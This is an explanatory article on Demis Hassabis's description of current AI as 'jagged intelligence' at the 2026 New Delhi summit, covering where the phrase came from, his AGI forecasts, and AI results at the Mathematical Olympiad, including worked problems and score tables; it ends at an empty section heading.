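# Demis Hassabis's description of current AI as "jagged intelligence" (New Delhi, February 2026)

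## What Hassabis said in New Delhi and where the phrase came from

"Jagged intelligence" describes how current artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder, or even much easier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the phrase in July 2024. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, used it on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he gave this unevenness as one reason he thought AI did not yet match human intelligence.

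He was referring mostly to large language models, such as those behind Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. They then train it to answer questions, work through problems step by step and carry out tasks on a computer.

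### Hassabis and the summit

Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. As a teenager he worked for the British game studio Bullfrog, and later earned a doctorate at University College London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. He and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins with a model called AlphaFold2. He no longer runs the lab. In August 2026, Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent.

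The summit ran from 16 to 20 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It was the first held in the Global South in a series of international AI meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. More than 110 countries and 30 international organisations took part, according to *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI published in The Tribune.

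Hassabis made the remark about jagged intelligences in New Delhi on 18 February, at the Research Symposium on AI and Its Impact, a one-day meeting of researchers within the summit. He was speaking with Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Department of Data Science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Hassabis spoke in public at least twice more in India that week. On 17 February he was in Bengaluru, in conversation with Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science; IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) is the transcript. On 19 February, the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi formally opened the summit, Hassabis gave a short plenary speech.

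Press reports confuse some of these details. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, put the session with Ravindran on a Tuesday, but 18 February was a Wednesday, the day also given in IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026) and AI Spectrum India both describe the conversation as a keynote, but Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) uses that word for the plenary speech. Hassabis did not make the jaggedness remark in that speech. He also forecast human-level AI "maybe within the next five years", whereas he had told Ravindran five to eight.

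Hassabis had made almost the same remark in his Bengaluru talk a day earlier, with the same mathematical example, so the New Delhi remark was neither a slip nor improvised.

### The question and the three gaps

When asked in New Delhi whether current AI systems match human intelligence, Hassabis replied, "I don't think we are there yet." NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* and the Business Insider report *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas* (2026) both give this wording.

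Hassabis was measuring current AI against artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no agreed meaning. Business Insider described it as a hypothetical machine intelligence that reasons like people and can solve problems by methods outside its training. The same article cited Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the software company Databricks, who holds that today's chatbots already qualify. Hassabis uses a much stricter definition. In Bengaluru he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities that humans can", and said he had used that definition for as long as he had worked on AI. Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment* reported the same definition from New Delhi. Under this definition, a system with even one lasting gap in its cognitive abilities is not AGI, however impressive its other abilities are.

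Hassabis named three such gaps. The first was continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. He said developers train a model and then it is "kind of frozen" when it goes out into the world. The adjustable numbers inside it stop changing. A model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but the next user gets the same model. Hassabis wanted systems that learn from experience as they work and adapt to the person and the task.

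Hassabis's second point was about long-term planning. He said current systems can plan over the short term, but people make plans that span years, and the systems "don't really have that capability at the moment."

He then turned to consistency, which he called "probably one of the biggest issues". He said today's systems are "kind of like jagged intelligences", very good at certain things and very poor at others, "including sometimes the same things". As an example, he said they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but sometimes get elementary maths wrong "if you pose the question in a certain way". He concluded that a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness".

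The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Over two days, contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. The problems require no university mathematics, but they are hard to start because each needs an idea that no textbook method supplies. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal, and the contestants are already the best young mathematicians their countries could find. An error in elementary maths looks bizarre next to success at this level, which is why the example works so well in a talk.

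Consistency was the most distinctive item on Hassabis's list. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who teaches at New York University, spoke at the same symposium and was harsher about current AI. DQIndia's summary of his talk includes a lack of persistent memory and weak long-term planning, which overlap with Hassabis's first two gaps, but does not mention consistency. LeCun wanted a shift to another kind of system, one that simulates how its surroundings will change in response to its actions. Hassabis did not present his three gaps as a reason to abandon the current approach. Panda reported that he expected models like Gemini to be a critical part of the eventual solution, with further learning and planning methods built on top.

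### Two claims in one remark

The remark is loosely worded, as spoken remarks are, and it contains two separate claims.

When Hassabis said that systems are very good at certain things and very poor at others, he was describing *unevenness across tasks*. With the words "including sometimes the same things", he made a different claim, about *inconsistency under rewording*, in which a system gets the same sum right in one phrasing and wrong in another. A system can be both good and poor at the same thing only if something else varies, and his mathematical example shows that he thought this was the wording of the question.

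Unevenness across tasks and inconsistency within a task can each occur without the other. A chess engine beats every grandmaster but cannot add up a shopping bill. Its abilities are very uneven, but nobody would call it inconsistent, because its strength at chess does not depend on how the request is presented. A tutoring program could be middling at every school subject but change its answer to a word problem when Sunita buys the apples instead of Tom. Its scores across subjects would be even, but it would still be unreliable in the way Hassabis described.

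People can work around unevenness once they know where the weak areas are. Inconsistency is harder to work around, because a right answer to one version of a question is poor evidence about the next version. Researchers measure unevenness by comparing scores across many abilities, but to detect inconsistency they have to ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answer changes.

Most of the coverage reported the first claim but omitted the second. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quoted him as saying that systems are very good at certain things "but very poor at certain things", and left out the words about the same things. Outlook Business and DQIndia both wrote about consistency across tasks. The fuller wording is still reliable, because ANI and Panda each transcribed it with only trivial differences. NDTV's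 reporter also included the point about phrasing.

Observer also changed which systems Hassabis was describing. Its article opens with the Google DeepMind model that reached gold standard at the IMO in 2025, then asks why "these same models" get elementary questions wrong. In ANI's text, Hassabis spoke only of "today's systems". He may well have had his own company's model in mind, because he had used Gemini as the example in an interview the year before. But his New Delhi remark covers the whole field, so evidence about any leading company's systems is relevant to it. The remark also leaves open whether the same system solves Olympiad problems and fails elementary ones. A model that a lab sets up specially for the Olympiad, with a great deal of computing time for each problem, is not necessarily the model that gets a simple sum wrong in a chat window.

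He was also careful about frequency, saying that systems "sometimes can still" make such mistakes and offering no rate. Read strictly, that is a modest claim, and a handful of examples from early 2026 would establish it. The standard he held the systems to matters more. According to Business Insider, he added that experts in mathematics would not get an easy problem wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* reports a slightly narrower claim, that experts do not fail at easier versions of problems they have already mastered. Mathematicians do make slips in arithmetic, but Hassabis presumably meant that their grasp of easy material does not depend on how a problem is phrased.

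### Where the phrase came from

The word "jagged" was applied to AI before the phrase "jagged intelligence" appeared. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland III, Ethan Mollick and six colleagues posted *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper about a field experiment with knowledge workers who used AI. They used "jagged" to describe the limit of what AI can do, which they pictured as an irregular line with some tasks inside it and others outside, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level".

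Karpathy, who had helped found OpenAI, applied it to the intelligence itself. Garson O'Toole, who traces the origins of sayings, collected the posts in a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*. On 25 July 2024 Karpathy published a post on X under the heading "Jagged Intelligence". He presented this as "the word I came up with" for the strange fact that the best language models can solve complex mathematical problems and at the same time struggle with "some very dumb problems". His example was two days old: asked which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9, a model had got it wrong. (The larger number is 9.9. One would make the mistake by reading the digits after the point as whole numbers, so that eleven beats nine.)

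Three minutes later Mollick replied that he and his co-authors had written about the "jagged frontier" of AI the year before. Karpathy answered that he was now doubting himself and might have come across it. O'Toole concludes that the earlier paper probably inspired the coinage. That is plausible, but Karpathy did not remember having seen the paper, so his answer supports "maybe" better than "probably". Dell'Acqua and colleagues were the first to describe what AI can and cannot do as "jagged", though the phrase "jagged intelligence" began with Karpathy.

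The original uses, in the 2023 paper and Karpathy's post, both concern unevenness across tasks. Neither definition mentions a system that passes and fails the same question depending on its wording. Hassabis's version includes this, which makes his claim stronger and easier to test.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, used a variant of the phrase in an interview on Lex Fridman Podcast's *#471* (2025), released on 5 June 2025. He called the current phase of AI "artificial jagged intelligence", or AJI, a play on AGI, and described it as the stage before AGI. The underlying phrase was more than ten months old when Business Insider's *AI leaders have a new term* (2025) quoted him on its origin: "I don't know who used it first, maybe Karpathy did."

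Hassabis was using the phrase "jagged intelligence" by August 2025, when he told the Google for Developers podcast about a Gemini model that could reach gold-medal level at the IMO and still make avoidable mistakes in high-school mathematics, as recounted in The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*. He has not claimed the phrase as his own. On Google DeepMind's own podcast (transcribed in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*), he drew the same contrast between Olympiad medals and trivial errors of logic, and introduced the phrase with "sometimes people call it". After New Delhi, some reports gave the impression that the phrase was his. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that Hassabis "calls this" jagged intelligence, and Observer also named nobody else.

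## What Hassabis means by the phrase, from his other interviews and writings

Hassabis described the problem before he used the word "jagged" for it. In a January 2025 interview, he said that AI models were "not consistent across the board". They were very strong in some things but "surprisingly weak and flawed in other areas", whereas he wanted an AGI to behave robustly on every cognitive task. He also said that the models lacked long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), and could not invent their own scientific hypotheses.

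That answer was about unevenness across tasks. Hassabis did not mention the wording of questions, and he could not yet contrast elementary mistakes with an Olympiad gold medal, because Google DeepMind's model did not reach gold standard until that summer. In August 2025, he used the phrase and cited the medal on Release Notes, Google's podcast for developers. According to Google's page for the episode, he and the host, Logan Kilpatrick, also discussed Game Arena, a site where AI models play games against each other. Google presented the site as a benchmark on the way to AGI.

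### The causes he named in December 2025

Hassabis gave his fullest explanation in December 2025, on Google DeepMind's own podcast. The host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, raised the contrast between AI winning Olympiad medals and making basic mistakes. This time he also said that chatbots make mistakes if someone poses a question in a certain way. He then said that the same systems perform at PhD level in some things and below high-school level in others. He used "consistency" for both problems, which he would also treat as one in New Delhi.

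He then offered several causes, and he did not think that they were all the same kind of fault.

One cause Hassabis has given for uneven performance is the form of a model's input. Software splits text and images into small units, called tokens, before the model processes them. A token is often a whole word or a large piece of one, so the model does not receive the letters one at a time. Hassabis said this was why models sometimes miscount the letters in a word, and that the way software divides up an image can cause similar errors. If he is right, a miscounted letter is weak evidence about a model's reasoning, because the input lacks the detail needed to count correctly.

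Another cause is the way models use their thinking time. Newer systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Hassabis said this improves the answers. But he doubted that the systems reliably spend the extra time checking their work, or calling tools such as a calculator to check it. "Maybe we're only 50% of the way there," he said.

When Fry asked about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, Hassabis described a further fault, saying that a model sometimes "forces itself to answer when it probably shouldn't". Fry asked whether Gemini could attach a confidence score to its answers, as AlphaFold does to its protein structures. Hassabis thought it could and should, but explained that the probability a language model calculates for each next token won't serve as that score, because it measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how likely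 a whole statement is to be true. A true sentence can have a low probability because there are many other ways to phrase the same fact. Hassabis wanted models to check a draft answer before giving it. For now, he said, using them is a little like talking to someone on a bad day who tells you the first thing that comes to mind.

Hassabis did not link this last fault to jaggedness himself, but the two are easy to connect. If a model guesses when two answers look about equally good, a change of phrasing could easily change its answer. If it declined to answer in such cases, the user could at least see that it had failed.

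Hassabis said each of these faults "can be fixed and then you can see what's left". He was confident about the individual repairs but left open whether they would add up to a consistent system. Jaggedness might turn out to be only a collection of separate bugs, or fixing them might reveal a deeper weakness. The claim is hard to prove wrong because he gave no list of faults and no date for fixing them, but it does imply that particular errors, such as miscounted letters, should disappear once developers deal with their specific causes.

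### The written version

Most of these statements come from talks and podcasts, where a speaker can easily put a point badly. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an edited conversation in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, is the best evidence that he means what he says about how questions are worded. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, asked him what was missing from current systems. Hassabis named creativity first and called consistency "the other missing feature". He said the systems can solve very complicated Olympiad problems, but "if you pose the question slightly differently" they can still get elementary maths wrong. He added that this would not happen to a human mathematician.

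"Slightly differently" is more precise than "in a certain way", the phrase he uses in his talks. It implies that the model gets one version of the question right and that a small change is enough to make it fail. A question posed "in a certain way" might be a trick question that would also fool people.

Later in the same conversation he broadened the word's meaning again, saying that any candidate for AGI should have "the consistency across the board" to cover the whole range of human abilities, including intuitive leaps of discovery. Here consistency means something close to completeness. A system that answered every elementary question correctly in every phrasing, but never had an original idea, would still fail this test. So when Hassabis calls AI inconsistent, readers have to look at his example to know which complaint he is making.

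### A blunder at chess

In April 2026, Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, asked Hassabis why models that reason impressively still fail on things that a smart undergraduate would get right. According to StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), a machine transcript of the interview, Hassabis said that he sometimes plays chess against Gemini, and that all the leading models are "pretty poor at games". As a former chess prodigy, he can read the reasoning a model writes out before its move and quickly tell whether it is useful.

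He said he had noticed a pattern in which the model considers a move, works out that it is a blunder, and looks for a better one but does not find it. Then "it kind of goes back to that move and does it anyway".

In the games Hassabis described, the model correctly wrote that a move was bad and then played it anyway. Ignorance of chess would not explain this, because a player who did not know that a move loses a piece would play it without any sign of concern. Hassabis concluded that something might be missing in the systems' "introspection about [their] own thought process". He also said that models seem to overthink and get caught in loops, and he suggested that developers could monitor the reasoning as it unfolds and interrupt it.

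The chess example is good, but it does not rule out ignorance. The model played the blunder because it could not find a better move, and chess skill is mostly the ability to find better moves. If the position held a safe alternative, a stronger player would have seen it, so the failure was partly one of skill. If every move was bad, the model was right to go back to the least bad one. The reasoning a model writes out also may not describe the calculation that produced the move. Hassabis gave no position or game record, so nobody can check which of these happened. The example still shows why he looks for the fault in self-checking, since more chess knowledge would not obviously fix a system that writes down a correct objection and then ignores it.

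It also fits the remedy he favours. In the December podcast he compared today's models with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had a neural network that suggested plausible moves and a separate search procedure that explored where those moves led and chose among them. If the network suggested a bad move, the search could reject it. A language model has to do both jobs in one stream of text, and nothing forces the later text to be consistent with the earlier. Hassabis said that developers did not yet know how to use language models as reliably as his team had used the network in AlphaGo, though he admitted that Go was much easier because it is only a game. In April he told Tan that his lab was going back to some of those older methods. Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, a second automatic transcript of the interview, includes his mention of Monte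 Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore moves.

### How much he thought was missing

Hassabis was optimistic about the chess fault. He called the gaps in reasoning "huge" but said fixing them might take only "one or two tweaks". In the same answer he used the phrase "jagged intelligence" and again contrasted Olympiad gold with elementary errors, so his optimism applies to the problem he described in New Delhi.

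He was less sure what it would take to reach AGI. Earlier in the interview he had listed what was still unsolved: continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and getting systems "to be more consistent across the board". He thought existing techniques might be enough, with incremental improvements and more scale, but he put the chance that one or two big ideas were still missing at about 50-50. He did not expect more than two. Both transcripts agree on this passage.

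These odds cover the entire list, so they do not mean that Hassabis saw an even chance of needing a breakthrough to make models consistent. His remark about tweaks suggests that he expected any breakthrough to concern memory or continual learning instead.

In April, Hassabis put the odds that another breakthrough would be needed at about even, which was a little more hopeful than his earlier estimates. According to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast he recorded at Davos in January, he expected to need one or two more real breakthroughs. Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed him there, quoted him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026) as saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". In *Dædalus*, he said he would not be surprised if AGI still required a small number of breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the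 neural network design behind today's language models. The change in his estimate is real but small, and part of it may come from the summary's wording.

His definition of AGI did not change in the meantime. He repeated it to Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast 20VC, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed.

### Shorter forecasts, the same gap

In October 2026 Hassabis told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI within two to three years. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala reported these words in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* and calculated that the forecast meant 2028 or 2029. The Journal gave his earlier forecast as three to five years, and most outlets that picked up the story described a simple change from that range to the new one. Kanchwala noted that other reports disagreed about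 what Hassabis had said before.

Reports of when Hassabis expects AGI disagree because he has given many different figures. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces a forecast of five to ten years to an Axios interview in December 2025. His two New Delhi forecasts did not match. He told Tan "2030 or something like this". At Stanford, in the week of Google's May developer conference, he gave a date that appears as "20, 30 plus or minus a year" in the automatic transcript McDowell (2026) published in June. He must have meant the year 2030, because he had just said that AGI was only a few years away. A Chinese report, 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), gives the Stanford forecast as three to five years, which does not match the transcript.

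It is easier to compare the forecasts as calendar dates:

| When he spoke | What he forecast | When AGI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| 18 February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031 to 2034 |
| 19 February 2026 | Maybe within five years | By early 2031 |
| April 2026 | About 2030 | About 2030 |
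| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's expected date for AGI moved several years closer between February and October 2026, but it hardly changed between January 2025 and October 2026. In the January 2025 interview, straight after listing the missing capabilities, he said that AGI was probably three to five years away. By October 2026, that forecast would have put AGI fifteen to thirty-nine months away, and his forecast that month of "two to three years" falls inside that range. His forecasts lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again, and two of them, given on consecutive days, differ by up to three years. They are rough impressions, and it would be a mistake to read much into any one revision.

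Hassabis's account of the consistency gap did not change when his predicted dates for AGI did. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), which summarises the Journal interview in Ukrainian, reports that he still expected AGI, unlike today's models, to be able to think consistently and offer original ideas. The Ukrainian adverb translated here as "consistently" can also mean "in an orderly way", so this is weaker evidence than a quotation would be. But it matches what he had been saying since January 2025, and he does not say in any of the reports that the problem has been solved.

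Hassabis's confidence grew for other reasons. At Stanford he pointed to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and use other software. He said they had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" that year, and that several technologies he had thought were further off were coming together. 24matins also attributes his confidence to progress in agents. 澎湃新闻 cites the success of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis runs, but its results have little to do with whether a chatbot gives the same answer to two versions of a sum.

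Hassabis does not explain in these interviews why he expects developers to make their models consistent so quickly. He holds that AGI requires consistency and that current systems lack it, so if AGI is two or three years away, developers must solve the problem within that time. Yet in April he thought there was an even chance that AGI still needed at least one big idea that nobody had yet had, and nobody can predict when such an idea will come. He may have good grounds for expecting fast progress, perhaps from research that Google has not published.

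His stock example may also be going out of date. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, written in November after he had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick (2026) said that "the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He still found important areas in which AI fell well behind people, but said they had become harder to describe. This is roughly what one would expect from Hassabis's December remark, with simple faults fixed but other weaknesses remaining. However, this is one experienced user's impression of one company's model. It shows only that elementary errors no longer struck Mollick as the main problem, not that they have stopped.

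### How far to trust him

Hassabis is well placed to know about these faults. Until August 2026 he ran the laboratory that builds Gemini, and could see test results and unreleased models that outsiders could not. His complaint about inconsistency also went against his interests in one way, since he was telling customers that his own product makes elementary mistakes. People seldom invent such admissions. His statements are good evidence that these errors occurred and that people inside a leading lab considered them a serious problem.

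These interviews and writings are much weaker evidence of anything more exact. Hassabis never said how often the errors happen, and he offered no experiments to support his explanations of them. He said the same thing in many places, but that repetition doesn't corroborate it. When he raised the point, Fry, Manyika and Tan did not press him or ask for an example of a question that a model had failed. Fry was hosting a podcast for Hassabis's company, and Manyika was a Google colleague.

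He also had a reason to want people to believe that AI was unfinished, even though that view is unflattering to Gemini. In the December podcast he said that if AGI needed more scientific innovation, "I would back us to be the place to do it". Google DeepMind is known for research, so it has an advantage over its rivals if scale alone is not enough.

His forecasts warrant more suspicion. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers spoke with too much certainty, and said there might be "some ulterior motives behind some of that messaging", such as raising money. Isomorphic Labs, which he heads, closed a $2.1 billion funding round that same month, according to 澎湃新闻. 24matins reports that he admits to using a more urgent tone so that governments, economists and the public will take AGI seriously.

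Hassabis's job had changed by the time of the Journal interview. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had taken over Gemini's development when the next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left. In his farewell note to staff as chief executive, Hassabis said that AGI was close. He was no longer responsible for selling Gemini, but as Alphabet's chief scientist and the head of Isomorphic, he still had much to gain if investors believed him.

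## Competition results in Olympiad mathematics and chess

Hassabis's favourite example of jagged intelligence includes the claim that AI systems can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only students compete for medals, but several AI systems have written proofs that would have earned a student gold. In that sense his claim was true when he made it in New Delhi, and by the end of 2026 AI systems could do more than he had claimed.

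### From silver to gold

Google DeepMind first came close to a gold medal in 2024, with two specialised programs: AlphaProof, which worked on algebra and number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the programs solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the solutions. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in the competition, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither program solved either of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

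The programs worked under different conditions from students. Experts first translated the problems by hand into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof then searched for a series of steps that passed Lean's checks. It learned from each proof it found, and during the contest it kept training on variations of the contest problems. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

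The 2025 result was achieved under conditions much closer to a student's. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a version of Google's language model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. It solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 points, the cutoff for a gold medal that year. This time the Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs, using the same criteria they use for students.

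Google DeepMind published only an outline of the method. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini follows several lines of reasoning at once and combines them before answering. For the Olympiad, the company trained the model further on theorem proving and multi-step problems, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching Olympiad questions. Luong and Lockhart did not say how much computing this took. The organisers confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but they did not examine the system that produced them. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

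In his *Dædalus* conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that the gold-medal model converts each problem into a formal mathematical language and then revises a proof until it is verifiably correct. Deep Think did not work that way in 2025. The description is closer to AlphaProof, whose paper is cited in the passage's endnote, but even in 2024 people translated the contest problems for that system. Hassabis, or whoever edited the conversation, seems to have conflated the two systems.

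The mistake matters because Hassabis contrasts the gold medal with chatbots' errors in arithmetic. A language model wrote the proofs in prose, with no formal checker to catch a false step. If the medal had gone to a search program with a checker vetting every step, it would not be very surprising that a chatbot without one gets sums wrong. The real result therefore supports his contrast better than his account of it does.

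OpenAI reached the same score that summer. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), it did not enter the contest but ran an experimental model on the problems under the students' time limits, without internet access or other tools. GDN Online reported that three former Olympiad medallists from outside the company graded the answers. OpenAI also said that it had not built the model specially for the Olympiad, a claim that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the most impressive part of the result. OpenAI's result is weaker evidence because the company chose its own graders instead of submitting to the organisers, but the two results agree closely. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6.

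The publicly available models were much weaker. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on newly set competitions, so the answers cannot have been in their training data. Across its seven competitions, the best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the top 1% of human participants. But on the 2025 Olympiad, which requires full proofs, the models it tested scored below 40%. So in the summer of 2025, the gold-standard systems and the chatbots that people caught making silly mistakes were mostly different systems. Popular Science illustrated its report on the Olympiad with a multiplication that ChatGPT had got wrong, but ChatGPT's users could not yet try the experimental models that had reached gold standard.

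The gap between them may have been smaller than those scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* that models available in March 2025 already had much of the "raw material" for solving problems at this level, and that Deep Think had merely realised that potential. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the public models on the Olympiad paper, solved one problem when given four attempts.

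### The problem that both models missed

Problem 6 in 2025 was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be laid on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares, without overlaps, so that exactly one square in every row and exactly one in every column stays uncovered. The tiles can be any size.

Most people would start by leaving the diagonal uncovered. That leaves a staircase on each side, and each staircase needs one tile for each of its 2,024 steps, or 4,048 tiles in all. On a grid of two or three squares a side, nothing beats the diagonal, so someone who tries small cases first will probably trust it. The pattern breaks at four. There the diagonal needs six tiles, but five are enough:

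```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Each letter marks a tile and each dot an uncovered square. Four thin tiles surround a square one like the sails of a windmill. Because 2,025 is 45 times 45, a larger arrangement of the same kind fits the full grid and reduces the total to 2,112 tiles. A contestant has to find this arrangement and then do the much harder part, proving that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles.

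This was a combinatorics problem, like the two that AlphaProof missed the year before. Google DeepMind's systems were uneven even within Olympiad mathematics, with combinatorics as a weak subject, though three problems are a small sample.

### Full marks in 2026

Later models overcame this weakness. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. It was the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems after the students' exam,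 that the models worked to a time limit without human help, and that the companies sent the solutions to the organisers for grading.

People outside the labs could now run the same test for themselves. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, from a company that makes an AI coding tool, published a more detailed trial. These are the best scores it recorded for each model, with the points for each problem and the cost of the run:

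| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
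| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

The weaker models lost most of their points on Problems 2, 3 and 6. People also struggled with at least two of these problems, as the median contestant got full marks on Problem 1 but only one point on Problem 2 and none on Problem 3. This pattern is not jagged in Hassabis's sense, because no model in the trial did anything like solving Problem 3 while failing Problem 1.

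Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's trial and 35 in Cline's. The graders may have marked differently. But language models' output is usually partly random, so Kimi K3 may have solved a problem in one trial and failed it in the other. That would mean its performance was inconsistent even on the same question.

All eight models got full marks on Problem 1, which Evan Chen (2026) solves in half a page in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*. A blackboard holds 2,026 whole numbers, all greater than 1. Each move replaces two numbers that are still greater than 1 with two others. The first is their greatest common divisor (the largest number that divides both). The second is their least common multiple (the smallest number that both divide) divided by the first number. Starting from 4 and 8, the moves give 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, where the process stops. Contestants had to prove that the process always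 stops with exactly one number above 1, and that this number does not depend on the choice of pairs.

The first part is routine. If the two chosen numbers share no factor, the move puts a new 1 on the board, and no later move can change it. If they do share a factor, the move makes the product of all the numbers on the board smaller. The product never grows and the board can hold only a limited number of 1s, so the moves must run out. Every move leaves at least one number above 1, and if two were left the player could move again, so exactly one remains at the end.

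The key idea in the second part is to count how many times a single prime divides each number. Two divides 4 twice and 8 three times, so the counts are 2 and 3. A move leaves the smaller count alone and subtracts it from the larger one, so the counts go from 2 and 3 to 2 and 1, then to 1 and 1, and finally to 1 and 0. Subtracting one number from another like this does not change their greatest common divisor, a fact Euclid used more than two thousand years ago. The greatest common divisor of all 2,026 counts therefore never changes. At the end, every count is zero except the surviving number's, so that count must equal the greatest common divisor. The same is true for every prime, and these counts together determine the number.

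The proof uses only school arithmetic. A system that can find it has ample knowledge of multiplication and division, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation if the same system gets an elementary sum wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

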